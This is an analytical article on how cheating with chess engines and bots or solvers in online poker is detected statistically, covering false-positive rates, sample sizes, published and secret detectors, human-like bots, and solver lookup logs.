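The odds that a player cheated depend partly on how common cheating is, so a z-score of 4 does not mean they are 31,573 to 1. Regan estimates that about one player in 10,000, perhaps nearer one in 5,000, cheats in person, and about one in 50 cheats online. He bases both estimates on his experience and broad data because nobody has a direct count.

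In a million in-person performances, 100 would then involve cheating and 999,900 would not. About 32 of the honest ones would reach 4 by chance. If all 100 cheating performances also reached 4, the test would flag about 132 performances, and about 24% of those would be honest. Online, a million performances would include 20,000 by cheats and produce about 31 false positives.

The assumption that every cheat reaches 4 is generous, since many will have taken too little help. With a power of 20%, only one cheat in five does:

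| Setting | Power | Cheats flagged | Honest players flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 100% | 100 | 32 | 24% |
| In person | 20% | 20 | 32 | 61% |
| Online | 100% | 20,000 | 31 | 0.15% |
| Online | 20% | 4,000 | 31 | 0.8% |

The same score is therefore strong evidence of cheating online but weak evidence in a playing hall, which is why the in-person threshold is higher. At a threshold of 5, a million performances would produce only 0.3 false positives, compared with 20 flagged cheats if the test still catches 20% of them. About 1 in 70 flagged players would be honest. The Court of Arbitration for Sport requires "comfortable satisfaction" of guilt, which Regan interprets as 99 to 99.9% confidence. Even a score of 5 falls slightly short of this standard if the test misses most cheats.

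Regan disagrees that power matters here. He argues that if a test catches only a tenth of cheats, a brilliant honest player is also only a tenth as likely to reach the threshold, so the odds that a flagged player cheated stay the same. That would be true if the power were low because, say, only one player in ten was tested at random, but not if it is low because cheats take little help. In that case the cheats' z-scores fall but honest players' scores don't, and one honest player in 31,574 still reaches 4. The difference determines whether most players flagged in person are cheats, but it hardly matters online, where flagged players are overwhelmingly cheats either way.

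### How many moves the test needs

Suppose that help from an engine raises a player's match rate by $\Delta$ per move, and that the result of a single move has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Over $n$ moves the player gains $n\Delta$ extra matches on average. Chance variation grows more slowly, to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The expected z-score is the first divided by the second:

$$z = \frac{n\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma} \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \left(\frac{z\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

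For a player who normally matches the engine on half of their moves, $\sigma$ is 0.5. If that player copies every move from the same engine that the investigator uses, the match rate rises to 100%, so $\Delta$ is also 0.5 and reaching a z-score of 5 takes 25 moves, roughly one game. A player rated 2800 already matches 61% of the time, so copying raises the match rate by less, and reaching the same z-score takes 39 moves.

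In practice a cheat may use a different engine, or a different setting, and match the investigator's engine on perhaps 80% of moves. With $\Delta$ at 0.3, the formula gives 69 moves. The average cheat of this kind reaches 5 at that length, so about half would still fall below it. Catching nine in ten takes about 100 moves, and more after correcting for dependence between moves. Regan is comfortable with 50 moves for the full test and prefers 100, usually four games, for screening. He told Time that he typically needs at least four games to see a pattern, because a top player can match the engine on every move of one game without help.

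Since $\Delta$ is squared, halving the effect of the help quadruples the number of moves required. The test therefore takes longer to detect occasional help than constant help.

Collecting more games does not always solve the problem, because the effect of an error in the player's rating grows too. Between ratings of 1400 and 2800, the expected match rate rises by about 1.6 percentage points per 100 rating points. If an honest player is really 200 points better than the official rating, the error adds about 0.9 to the z-score over nine games with 25 tested moves each. Over 300 online games, it adds more than 5. The number of extra matches caused by the error grows in proportion to the number of tested moves, $n$, while chance variation grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, so a large enough sample will make any honest player whose rating is too low look like a cheat.

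This is common among young players. When the pandemic froze official ratings, Regan had to estimate how fast children were improving, and he used up to 30 points a month for those under 12. In 2024 he was still making such adjustments, often for more than half the entrants in a large open tournament. He has validated his method by resampling for sets of up to 16 games, and he warns against applying it to the hundreds of games that some professionals play online in half a year.

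### The cheats a strict threshold misses

Several grandmasters think the system misses too many cheats. Fabiano Caruana has said he takes Regan's results with "a large grain of salt" because he knows of a cheat the test missed. Evgeny Gleizerov called such algorithms a smokescreen that stops crude cheats but protects clever ones. Regan conceded part of the criticism when Time asked him about it: "It's fair enough to lament that my test is not so sensitive."

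He also said that, as a rule, he could catch someone who cheats on three moves per game over nine games. The sample-size reasoning suggests that this is optimistic for match counting alone. Nine games leave about 200 moves to test, with a standard deviation of about 7 matches. Even if the player would have missed the engine's choice on all 27 assisted moves without help, the z-score would be 3.8 before the correction for dependence. That score is well below 5, though it would amply support a case that has other evidence. The centipawn test could add evidence if the help prevented large mistakes.

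Regan defends this balance as deliberate, saying he accepted a less sensitive model in return for one that he can explain and that does not break in unexpected ways. Richard Smith, a statistician at the University of North Carolina, told Time that the approach was sound and fairly conservative, though it had not gone through formal peer review. A FIDE official said that, as of 2022, the federation had never punished a player on statistics alone. In practice, then, the high threshold had mattered less than a lower score combined with a phone, a confession or an arbiter's observations.

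Lowering the threshold would catch more cheats but also flag more honest players. Oxera's *Computer move?*, an analysis by an economics consultancy, adds that the right balance depends on how cheats behave. If most of them take only a little help, many of the players with extreme scores will be honest people who played unusually well, and a high threshold will still miss the cheats.

Critics have also argued that Regan's system flags honest players. Oxera cites a 2015 study by David Barnes and Julio Hernandez-Castro, who examined 120,000 games from before 2005, when cheating with an engine was nearly impossible. They found that the system would have marked at least 92 players as suspicious. Regan objects that they appear to have misread his procedure by treating a player's rank among all screening results as if it were a z-score from the full test. He notes that someone always ranks first,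 even when every player is honest. He did adopt their suggestion of a test for equally good top moves.

### Open and secret detectors

Websites have to judge far more games than Regan does, and they have data he usually lacks, such as the time spent on each move and whether the player switched to another window. Lichess, a free site run as a charity, publishes the code of two detectors. The repository *irwin* describes the older one, which analyses games with Stockfish and has a neural network assess the results. *Kaladin* applies another neural network to summary statistics about a player's games. According to a post in the site's forum thread *How Do Lichess Detect Cheater?*, Irwin looks for play typical of engines, while Kaladin looks for play untypical of the player.

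These networks can learn patterns that no one has written into an equation, but they need reliable examples of cheating. If the examples come from accounts the site has already banned, the network learns to repeat any mistaken bans. A single game also provides little evidence. Oxera describes a 2021 experiment on 5,000 Lichess games in which neural networks correctly classified only 52 to 57% of the games not used in training, barely better than guessing. The experiment used one small dataset and assumed that banned players had cheated in the games it included, so its results are better evidence of the task's difficulty than of Lichess's own accuracy.

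Chess.com keeps its detector secret. Its page *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* says the system weighs over 100 gameplay factors and bans players automatically when the combination is extremely improbable. Another page, *Fair Play And Cheat-Detection*, says the system's core is a statistical model that estimates how likely a human is to match the engine's top choices and to surpass the proven honest play of some of the greatest players. In 2022 the company had 20 people working on fair play, and its chief chess officer, Danny Rensch, told Time that its system was "by far the best in the world."

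The company keeps its methods secret because cheats read its announcements too. The Conversation likewise argues that would-be cheats who could read the code would know exactly how to avoid detection. This argument is convincing for signals such as mouse or browser habits, which a cheat could change once a site revealed them and still keep all the engine's help. It is less convincing for tests of move quality. Regan has published his equation and FIDE has published the thresholds, but a cheat who wants to stay below them has to take less help and so benefits less.

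Secrecy also makes it hard for accused players to defend themselves. A player facing Regan's test can argue that some moves came from home preparation or that the positions were unusually forcing, and another expert can rerun the calculation, which is deterministic. Someone banned by a secret system cannot know which of the 100 factors counted against them. Outsiders cannot check Rensch's claim either, because they do not know how many honest players the system flags or how many cheats it misses.

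Publishing code does not fully solve this either. In *Anti-cheating*, a discussion on a forum for chess programmers, scchess (2021) complained that Irwin's code was useless to outsiders in practice because it came without documentation of the inputs or the training data. Lichess had a legitimate reason to withhold some data. When it opened Kaladin's code, it erased the project's earlier history to keep information about users private. As with a game-playing bot, no one can reproduce a particular decision from the code without the trained network.

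Chess.com has tried a limited form of outside review. It gave well-known grandmasters a course of several hours on its detection system, under non-disclosure agreements, and published their testimonials. The grandmasters could judge whether the system's conclusions made sense to a strong player, but a course can't establish its error rates, and the agreements stop them from discussing the details. A site could instead let independent statisticians run its detector on a mix of closely supervised games and games in which volunteers used an engine with permission. The statisticians could then publish the false positive rate and how often the detector identified engine use at each level of help, without revealing the signals it uses.

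## Catching help on only a few moves

A player who asks an engine for one or two moves in a game still chooses all the others, and these dilute the evidence. Suppose help lifts a player's match rate from 50% to 90%, but on only one move in ten. Across all moves the rate rises by just 4 percentage points. For an expected z-score of 4, the sample-size formula then gives

$$n = \left(\frac{4 \times 0.5}{0.04}\right)^2 = 2{,}500 \text{ moves}$$

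With 25 tested moves per game, that is 100 games. Over a nine-round tournament, the same help gives an expected z-score of only 1.2, which about one in nine honest players reaches by chance.

Regan told Time that someone who cheats once or twice per game could gain an advantage without being caught, but that any pattern would show in the long run. But after 100 games, an honest player whose rating is 250 points too low would also reach a z-score of about 4.

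Slightly more help leads to scores that are suspicious but too low to act on. Regan (2013) estimated in *Littlewood's Law* that chance alone produces a score of 3.1 about once a week in prominent tournaments, so such a score is weak evidence of cheating on its own.

### What one or two moves are worth

Keren's simulation measured how much a cheat can gain from so little help. Both sides were copies of Stockfish set to a rating of 1500, and the helper was Stockfish at 3190, its highest rating setting. White always received the help. Keren ran a million games for each setting, so chance errors in the averages are below 0.001. Solving the Elo formula for the rating gap, $400 \log_{10}\bigl(E/(1-E)\bigr)$, turns the scores into rating gains:

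| Help for White | Average score | Gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | – |
| One well-chosen move | 0.705 | About 140 |
| Two well-chosen moves | 0.822 | About 255 |
| Five moves at random points | 0.585 | About 50 |

The timing of help mattered far more than the amount. One replacement at a random point made almost no difference, and five random replacements gained less than half as much as one well-chosen replacement. With a simpler method of choosing the moments, four replacements raised the score to 0.907. An investigator therefore cannot judge the harm from the number of assisted moves.

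The helper in the simulation examined every position, even in games where it replaced only one move. In a real game, a person or device would have to follow the play for long stretches to find the best moment to help. The help might show in only one move, but an arbiter or a camera would have much longer to detect the person or device following the game.

People would probably gain less than the engines did. Keren compared engine games with Lichess games between players rated 1500 to 1520 and found that the engines were better at turning an advantage into a win. From positions worth 0.75 points to White at move 30, the engines scored 0.81 and the humans 0.64. The average gap across the positions compared was about 0.08. Keren subtracts this from the result for one replacement to get a human estimate of 0.63, a gain of roughly 80 rating points. But the gap widens as the advantage grows, so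 the same subtraction may be too small for two replacements, which lead to bigger advantages.

The simulation also covers only one playing strength, and getting help doesn't change how its engines play their other moves. David Smerdon found that assisted players play worse on their unaided moves, which suggests that help affects people differently.

Detecting help on even one move per game would be slow. If the player would otherwise have missed the engine's choice, the help adds one match per 25 tested moves, which is again 4 percentage points, so reaching a z-score of 4 would take 100 games. Meanwhile the cheat's rating would rise, and the model would predict more matches. A rise of 140 points would account for more than half of the extra matches and increase the number of moves required from 2,500 to about 13,000.

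### Looking at when the good moves come

Match counting ignores which positions a player got right. Turk and Polson keep this information by recording the difficulty of the position and the quality of the move each time the player moves. They measure difficulty by how widely the engine's evaluations of the leading moves differ, and quality by centipawn loss with the sign reversed. They then plot quality against difficulty, so the game traces a path from one move to the next.

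In their model of honest play, quality falls when difficulty rises, so the dot slides back and forth along a sloping line. In their model of assisted play, quality rises one move after difficulty does. The dot moves right as the position gets harder, then up and to the left as a good move follows, and so it tends to travel in loops. The Lévy area measures the size and direction of these loops:

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \bigl(c_{t-1}\,q_t - c_t\,q_{t-1}\bigr)$$

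Here $c_t$ is the difficulty on turn $t$ and $q_t$ is the quality. An invented example has two players in the same six positions, with zero standing for average:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Lévy area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Anna's quality | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's quality | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Each player made one excellent move, so their average move quality is the same. Ben's came just after the hard position, so his path has an area.

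The signature of a path is an infinite list of numbers that describes its shape. It begins with the net change in each quantity, and later terms include an area for each pair of quantities. Turk and Polson also track the move number and the running count of engine matches, which makes four quantities and six areas. They compare these areas with those from the player's honest games.

A simulation shows what match counting misses. It generated honest games with an accuracy like Magnus Carlsen's, then moved the best moves to the hardest positions. The average centipawn loss (4.27), match rate (47.2%) and z-score (−1.05) stayed the same. The area test flagged 61% of the rearranged players within 40 games. No real player could make this exact swap, because a different move leads to different positions. An investigator could also address the problem without the area test, by counting matches in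 hard positions separately.

The area test, however, is poor at detecting help that is spread evenly over every move. Turk and Polson checked how often each method ranked an assisted game as more suspicious than an honest one, where guessing would be right half the time. When the help was spread evenly, a test of match rate and average quality was right every time, while the area test was right only 59% of the time. For rearranged games, the first test was right 49% of the time and the area test 95%. Turk and Polson recommend a test that uses both kinds of information, which was right 99% of the time for evenly spread help and 94% for rearranged games.

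### A test that can run after every game

Organisers want to check a player after each game, but with an ordinary z-score every extra check is another chance of a false positive. Turk and Polson's running test avoids this by keeping a single evidence score for the player, which starts at 1. After each game, the organiser works out $p$, the share of honest games that look at least as unusual, and multiplies the score by

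$$f(p) = \frac{1 - p + p\ln p}{p\,(\ln p)^2}$$

An ordinary game with $p = 0.5$ multiplies the score by 0.64, and a game so unusual that only one honest game in a hundred would match it ($p = 0.01$) multiplies it by 4.45. For an honest player, these factors average no more than 1.

The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the player is cheating, at odds that give no advantage if the player is honest. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching $100. The average holding at that point cannot exceed the original dollar, so at most one gambler in a hundred can get there. This is Ville's inequality:

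$$P(\text{the score ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the organiser flags a player whose score reaches 100. The chance of a false positive is at most 1%, however many games the player plays and however often the organiser checks the score. In Turk and Polson's simulation, none of 400 honest players reached 100 in 60 games.

For one simulated cheat, two of ten games supplied almost all the evidence. The score was 2.55 after three games, and a very unusual fourth game raised it to 45. The next five games were mostly ordinary and lowered it to 9.7. The tenth game was also unusual, raising the score to 173 and triggering the flag.

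The average change in the logarithm of the score per game, $c$, predicts how long detection takes:

$$\text{expected number of games} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{c}$$

For the heaviest assistance in the simulation, $c$ was 0.313. The formula gives $\ln 100 / c = 4.61 / 0.313 = 14.7$ games, close to the simulated median of 14. For moderate assistance, $c$ was 0.029, and the formula gives 159 games. But the test caught 46% of those cheaters within 60 games, because one or two very unusual games can push a score over the threshold early. The formula is therefore a poor guide when $c$ is small.

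For honest players $c$ was −0.295, so the score shrinks over time. It must also shrink for cheats who take only a little help, since $c$ crosses zero somewhere between honest play and moderate assistance. The test's chance of flagging those cheats levels off as games are added, and many will never be flagged, even in Regan's long run.

The 1% guarantee also applies to each player separately. A site that monitors 10,000 honest players could still flag up to 100 of them. To keep the chance of flagging anyone honest below 1%, it would need a threshold of one million. Even the heaviest assistance would then take about 44 games to detect instead of 15. Turk and Polson point out that the average of many players' scores remains valid without correction, but a high average shows only that somebody in the group probably cheated.

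### How much help the running test can find

Turk and Polson also simulated a cheat who takes help only after the hardest positions and plays honestly otherwise. Each match lasted 40 games, with 40 of the cheat's moves tested in each game:

| Assisted moves per game | Share of moves | Power over 40 games |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | Up to 13% | Almost none |
| 8 | 20% | 15% |
| 12 | 30% | 79% |
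| 20 | 50% | 100% |

Detection becomes likely once a player gets help on somewhere between a fifth and a third of all moves. In Keren's simulation, players got help on only one or two moves per game, far below that range. Turk and Polson therefore warn that the lack of a flag is not evidence of innocence.

Simple match counting can do better than the area test if the cheat does not deliberately play worse on other moves. If the cheat gets help on five moves per game, and the match rate on those moves rises from 50% to 90%, the 1,600 moves of such a match include 80 extra matching moves. The expected z-score is then 4, while the area test has almost no power at this level of help. The area test is most useful against a cheat whose total number of matching moves looks normal.

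All of this evidence comes from artificial games, and Turk and Polson built the one-move lag between difficulty and accuracy into the formula that generates them. The simulation shows that the test can detect this lag, but not that real cheats produce it. A player who consults an engine in a hard position would normally play its move immediately, not one turn later. Difficulty and accuracy would then rise together, the dot would move along a line that slopes the other way, and the area would stay near zero. Honest players might also show a lag, for example if they think hard in a complicated position, find a plan and then play the next few moves accurately.

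The test allows for such habits only if it has enough representative honest games from the player. In the simulation, the results settled after a few hundred games. A child who is improving quickly may not have that many recent games that still reflect how they play. As the next step, Turk and Polson propose adding engine help to games from public databases, which would at least replace the artificial honest players with real ones.

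### Using models of human play as a baseline

Regan's equation gives an obvious recapture and a strange-looking retreat the same probability if the engine rates them equally. Programs trained on human games can give the two moves different probabilities. The first well-known one, Maia, appeared in 2020 as nine models for ratings from 1100 to 1900. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced them with one model trained on 169 million games. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which correctly predicts 57.1% of human moves on a test where the original Maia scored 51.6%.

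Such a model could help detect occasional assistance because it identifies the positions where an honest player is unlikely to match the engine. Suppose that each of nine games contains five positions where the model gives players of a certain rating only a 2% chance of finding the engine's move. An honest player would find about one of those 45 moves. A cheat who gets help with one per game would find at least nine, which an honest player would do in about one of every 4 million sets of nine such games. Counting matches over all 225 tested moves would give that cheat a z-score of only about 1.2.

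The calculation depends heavily on the 2%. An honest player whose real chance of finding such moves is 6%, perhaps because of a talent for tactics, would find nine or more about once in 800 tries. A model can be good at predicting the most likely move and still get these small probabilities wrong, so developers would have to test them separately. Investigators would also have to select the hard positions before seeing what the suspect played.

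The clock is another source of error. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) compares two versions of a model, one trained with access to the players' clocks and one without, on positions where players had less than 5% of their starting time left. People made serious mistakes on 11.6% of these moves, the version with the clock on 11.4%, and the version without it on 9.5%. With ample time, the version without the clock instead played slightly worse than people.

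A detector built on that version would therefore underestimate how well honest players move when they have plenty of time, so they would look slightly too good. It would also overestimate how well they move in time trouble, where accurate moves should attract the most suspicion. The training data for the original Maia and Maia-3 excluded all positions from the point where a player first dropped below 30 seconds, so these models are least reliable there. The moves already played matter too. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that predicted 47.6% of human moves from the position alone and 55.2% in its full version, which also uses time and earlier moves.

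A baseline for the individual player would be better still, since players of the same rating have different strengths. According to *Matilda* (2026), adapting Maia to one person improved its predictions by 4 to 5 percentage points but took at least 5,000 of that person's games. A newer method, Maia4All, needs only about 20. But if the player was already cheating in those 20 games, the model will learn the assisted play as that player's normal play.

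### When the program plays like a person

The same models can also play. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built Allie, a program that imitates people's moves, thinking times and resignations. On Lichess, several versions of Allie and the original Maia played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. The best version's playing strength differed from its opponents' by 49 rating points on average. In recorded games, Allie resigned in 86% of the positions where the human had resigned and in 0.1% of the others.

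A program like this undermines every test described so far if a cheat sets it somewhat above their own strength. Its moves match the engine about as often as a slightly better human's would, and its play gets worse in hard positions, as an honest player's does. A reader of Regan's 2013 post foresaw a program that would be trained on one player's games and slowly raise its level. Regan replied that his own model could be developed to do this, and called the result "Randomized Bob+200."

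Bots that imitate human play still leave some traces. Players complained that Allie took too long over positions with only one reasonable move. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found that Maia favors captures and checks, as people do, but lacks their reluctance to move pieces backwards. Newer models are removing the timing differences. In severe time trouble, people took an average of 1.2 seconds per move. Dziwniel and Lu's model predicted 1.3 seconds when given the clock and 3.1 without it. It also predicts a separate thinking time for each possible move.

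Nobody has yet shown that such programs can pass as human. Allie's opponents knew they were playing a bot, and Dziwniel and Lu have not tested their model against people. But the code for Allie, Maia-3 and the model with the clock is public, so withholding it is no longer an option here either.

Bots that play like humans pose the greatest threat below elite level. Against opponents rated about 2500, the original Maia performed like a player rated 2138, and the best version of Allie like one rated 2528. Both are strong enough to beat almost everyone on a chess site, but relying on them would make a player rated 2800 weaker. An elite cheat still needs moves that people rarely find, and a good model of human play makes those moves stand out.

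For everyone else, the site needs evidence other than the moves. Regan suggests combining the z-score for move quality with one for behaviour such as clicks, window changes and timing. If the two scores are independent and given equal weight, the combined score is their sum divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so two scores of 3.5 make 4.95. But if a human-like program keeps the move score at zero, a behaviour score of 3.5 gives a combined score of only 2.5. The site would have to give behaviour more weight, and set the weights before seeing any player's scores.

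## Finding bots and assisted players in online poker

A chess investigator can grade every move, but good poker strategies often choose between actions at random, so investigators can learn little from a single poker decision. Although poker sites know exactly how much each account has won, high winnings are poor evidence of a bot because luck can produce them even over tens of thousands of hands.

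### How long luck hides a winner

In no-limit Texas Hold'em, a player's winnings over 100 hands typically have a standard deviation of about 100 big blinds. A strong professional's average over the same 100 hands is only about 5. The sample-size formula for chess moves works here too. If $w$ is the win rate and $s$ the standard deviation, both per 100 hands, the number of hands needed for an expected z-score of $z$ is

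$$N = 100\left(\frac{zs}{w}\right)^2$$

With $w = 5$ and $s = 100$, reaching a z-score of 3 takes $100 \times 60^2 = 360{,}000$ hands. A player who wins half as much needs 1.44 million.

Few accounts play that many hands. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, bought a year of records from a major site, covering 611,484 accounts at three levels of stakes. The median account had played 71 hands. The busiest 1% had played 58.5% of all the hands, or about 44,000 each. After that many hands, the standard error is still 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, about the size of the professional's edge.

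Most large winnings in these records did not last. Among accounts with at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, the best tenth averaged 32.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Those still playing in the next six months averaged 5.1 (both averages give busier players more weight). Potter van Loon and colleagues also estimated that skill outweighs chance after about 1,500 hands, but that result applies to a whole population, in which some players are far better than others. A single account's win rate still has a standard error of about 26 big blinds per 100 hands after 1,500 hands.

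Even a convincing z-score would show only that an account wins, and every good professional's account does too. A bot that just breaks even at the tables may still be profitable, because sites return part of the rake, the commission they take from most pots, through bonuses and reward schemes.

### Why a site cannot simply subtract the luck

The Pluribus researchers had the same problem with their 10,000 hands. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that Pluribus lost 7 big blinds per 100 hands on the raw results, with a standard error of 8.8. It showed a win of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands only after AIVAT removed much of the luck.

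AIVAT starts with an estimate of how much each situation is worth. If a pair of aces is worth 8 big blinds more than an average hand, AIVAT deducts 8 big blinds from the result of a player who is dealt aces. The expected deduction is zero, so the method doesn't bias the result over many hands. AIVAT treats the player's own random choices in the same way. If a program bluffs 30% of the time in some spot and a bluff happens to work, AIVAT corrects for the program having chosen to bluff that time. It also averages over the other cards the program could have held while making the same bets.

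The last two steps require the player's exact probabilities, which a poker site does not know for a stranger. The site can still correct for the cards, all of which it knows as the dealer, but this helps much less. In simulated two-player games in *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), correcting only for the cards cut the standard deviation by 18%, compared with 68% for the full method.

The gap is even wider in the Pluribus hands. Converting Kim and Sandholm's standard errors gives the number of hands needed to reach a z-score of 3 with a win rate of 5:

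| Method | Must the site know the player's probabilities? | Standard deviation per 100 hands | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw winnings | No | 88 | 279,000 |
| Cards corrected, older method | No | 85 | 260,000 |
| Cards corrected, less weight on uncertain estimates | No | 75 | 203,000 |
| Full AIVAT | Yes | 25 | 22,500 |

A site that holds a copy of the suspected program could use the full method. Otherwise it would have to estimate the suspect's strategy from the same hands it is judging, which is risky. Kim and Sandholm tuned the estimates of each situation's value to fit the Pluribus hands, and could then "prove" that each of the 14 players was a winner or, with different tuning, a loser. An investigator therefore has to settle on the luck correction before opening the suspect's records.

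### Playing too much like a solver

How an account plays is more informative than how much it wins. An investigator can't simply count matches with a solver's first choice, because a solver can vary its action in the same situation, but can count the actions that the solver would never take. Suppose a strong player takes such an action in 5% of decisions. That player would avoid them for 100 decisions in a row only about once in 170 times, so a clean record looks suspicious. But a player who has studied solver output until the error rate is 1% would have a clean record over 100 decisions 37% of the time.

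Many honest players now study in this way. Early solvers covered only positions solved in advance. According to Card Player's *Man vs. Machine*, tools released since mid-2023 let players set the stack sizes and the range of hands each side might hold. A detector trained on honest play from ten years ago would flag many honest players who study with solvers today.

A player can memorize good opening bets, but can hardly memorize how to play the last betting round with unusual stack sizes and three players in the pot. Accurate play in rare situations like this is therefore stronger evidence of computer help than accurate opening bets, provided the investigator chose the situations before looking at the suspect's actions.

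A site can also check whether the account mixes its actions in the solver's proportions. Distinguishing a player who raises 70% of the time from one who raises 60% takes about 200 comparable decisions for a z-score of 3. A match may again be innocent, because some players randomise deliberately, for example by glancing at the second hand of a clock. Comparing play with a solver's also misses exploitative bots like Patrick.

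### Accounts that play alike

Copies of the same bot should play almost identically, whether or not they play well. *How to profit from online poker bots* describes an early case in which a player looking for weak opponents found three accounts whose statistics were all similar, including how often they raised on the last card and how often they stayed in to the end. The three also played longer hours than any of the site's tens of thousands of other players.

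The strength of such a match depends on how many separate habits the statistics measure. On a hypothetical site with 10,000 accounts, suppose honest players' figures for each habit vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Two unrelated players would then agree to within one point on any given habit about 11% of the time. If ten habits are independent, the chance that they agree on all ten is about 1 in 3 billion. The site has 50 million pairs of accounts, so the chance that any honest pair matches this closely is only about 1 in 60.

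Poker habits are correlated. For example, someone who plays few hands also tends to bet them strongly. If the ten statistics carry only as much information as five independent ones, about 900 honest pairs on the same site would match. Players who learned from the same coach or charts would add more matches. A site can estimate the real number of honest matches by running the comparison on accounts it has already verified as human.

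### Timing, hours, devices and money

The other signals come from outside the cards. Gambling Commission's *RTS 11*, part of the British regulator's technical standards, suggests that operators look for players who often share tables, players at the same address who do so, odd statistics and chip dumping, in which one account loses to another on purpose. Card Player adds inhuman reaction times and bet sizes that hardly vary. All of these have innocent explanations:

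| Signal | Why it may point to bots | Honest explanation | What would help to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision timing | Delays are very short, or the same for easy and hard decisions | The player uses shortcut keys, or has many tables open and answers them in turn | Timing when only one table is open |
| Playing hours | The account plays for days with hardly a break | A full-time professional; relatives sharing an account, which may break the rules but involves no bot | An unannounced check on who is playing |
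| Shared device or address | One operator runs many accounts | Flatmates, a family or a student residence | Whether the accounts differ in style and timing |
| Money flows | Many accounts send their profits to one person | A backer who pays players' stakes in return for a share | Records of the agreement, and interviews with the players |
| One-sided losses | One account is passing chips to another | A beginner who plays badly against a regular opponent | Whether the losses go the same way over many sessions |

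A large number of hands is not strong evidence that an account is a bot. The busiest account in the records of Potter van Loon and colleagues played 764,890 hands in a year, or about 2,100 a day. A person playing ten tables at 70 hands an hour each could play a day's hands in three hours.

Several signals together make a stronger case only if they are independent. Students in one residence may share an internet connection, a coach and a habit of playing at night. An investigator who multiplied the odds for these three signals would be counting one fact, that the students live together, three times. Linking accounts also reduces the effect of luck. Twenty accounts with 18,000 hands each provide 360,000 hands, enough to measure the win rate of a single program that plays them all. The site has to link the accounts through evidence other than their winnings, because a group chosen for its winnings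 could consist of twenty lucky people.

Public research shows little about how well these signals work in practice. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) gives one of the few accounts of a real project. Two or three consultants and one or two in-house experts trained models on players' actions, connection addresses, hardware fingerprints and click timing. Early results were promising, but the company cancelled the project because nobody could predict how well the finished detector would work. Poor data may be part of the difficulty. *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) proposes a common file format for hands and suggests that it would make bot-detection tools easier to build.

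### Matching solver look-ups to live hands

A human who follows a solver leaves fewer of these traces, since there is only one account and a person is clicking. But if the solver runs on its maker's server, the maker has a log of what each customer looked up. If the log contains a request for the same cards, stacks and bets eight seconds before a player calls a large bet, that is evidence of real-time assistance, even if the player's style is ordinary.

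GTO Wizard, the training site whose program beat Slumbot, released a tool for such checks in September 2023. According to Card Player's *New World Series Of Poker Ownership Could Ban Online Cheats*, players could use it to check whether anyone had looked up a particular situation around the time of a suspicious hand. In early 2025 GGPoker, a large poker site, announced on Twitter that it had blocked 31 accounts after consulting GTO Wizard. *GGPoker Partners with GTO Wizard to Crack Down on Poker Cheaters* presents the bans as the first result of a partnership and quotes the site: "Poker should be individual vs. individual, not individual vs. machine." Readers can't tell from the number of bans alone how many matching look-ups GGPoker required or how many accounts it checked.

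A single match between a played hand and a solver lookup can be a coincidence. The flop, the first three shared cards in Texas Hold'em, has 22,100 possible combinations, but many differ only in which suit is which. Two unrelated flops are equivalent in this sense about once in 1,450 times. If a solver's customers look up 100 hands with the same betting and stacks during the minute in question, there is about a 7% chance that at least one has an equivalent flop. For ten hands chosen in advance, the chance of five or more accidental matches is about 1 in 4,000, but this figure does not apply if an accuser picks the ten most suspicious hands out of thousands.

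A player who folds and immediately looks up the hand in a solver is studying, even if the others are still playing it out. The site should therefore compare the time of the request with the time of the player's decision, rather than with the start and end of the hand. It also has to link the solver's customer to the poker account, because an opponent who has folded or a friend watching the table could have made the same request.

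When these checks succeed, they give stronger evidence than any similarity of style, because memorising solver output does not create an entry in the log. But they cover only solvers whose makers keep logs and agree to share them, and some makers sell live advice openly. In January 2025, one seller advertised "Real Time Assistance" on Reddit, showing an app advising a player at what looked like a real-money table, though it told customers on its website not to use the app in live play. In ASA's *GTOHero Ltd*, a ruling by Britain's advertising regulator, the seller argued that looking up solutions during play was not cheating, since it deceived nobody and gave no unfair advantage, and that bans were merely the policy of some sites. Without deciding what counts as cheating, the regulator found the advertisement misleading because at least some sites forbid such use, and told the company not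 to run it again in that form.

### Bot Farm Corporation

The best-documented bot business began with people playing by hand. *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024) traces it to a group of mathematically gifted students in Siberia. According to a passage republished by Longreads, they started in Omsk, where they borrowed from their parents and paid friends' stakes in return for a share of the profits. They practised with dried pasta for chips, and a university lecturer taught them probability. After a year or two, about 50 students came to the residence every evening to play through the night.

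A site watching them at that stage would have seen dozens of players who shared an address, had the same training and played during the same night hours, with money going back to the same few people. It could have concluded, wrongly at the time, that it had found a bot farm.

The students then built a program they called "the brain." In Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World’s Best Poker Bots*, a podcast about the investigation, Kit Chellel explains that the program let them play thousands of games a day instead of a few hundred. In 2012 and 2013 it beat programs from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Alberta in an international competition for poker programs. The students also began to franchise it to partners, who ran their own bot farms and handed over part of their winnings in exchange for access. Other players called the enterprise Bot Farm Corporation, or BF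 Corp.

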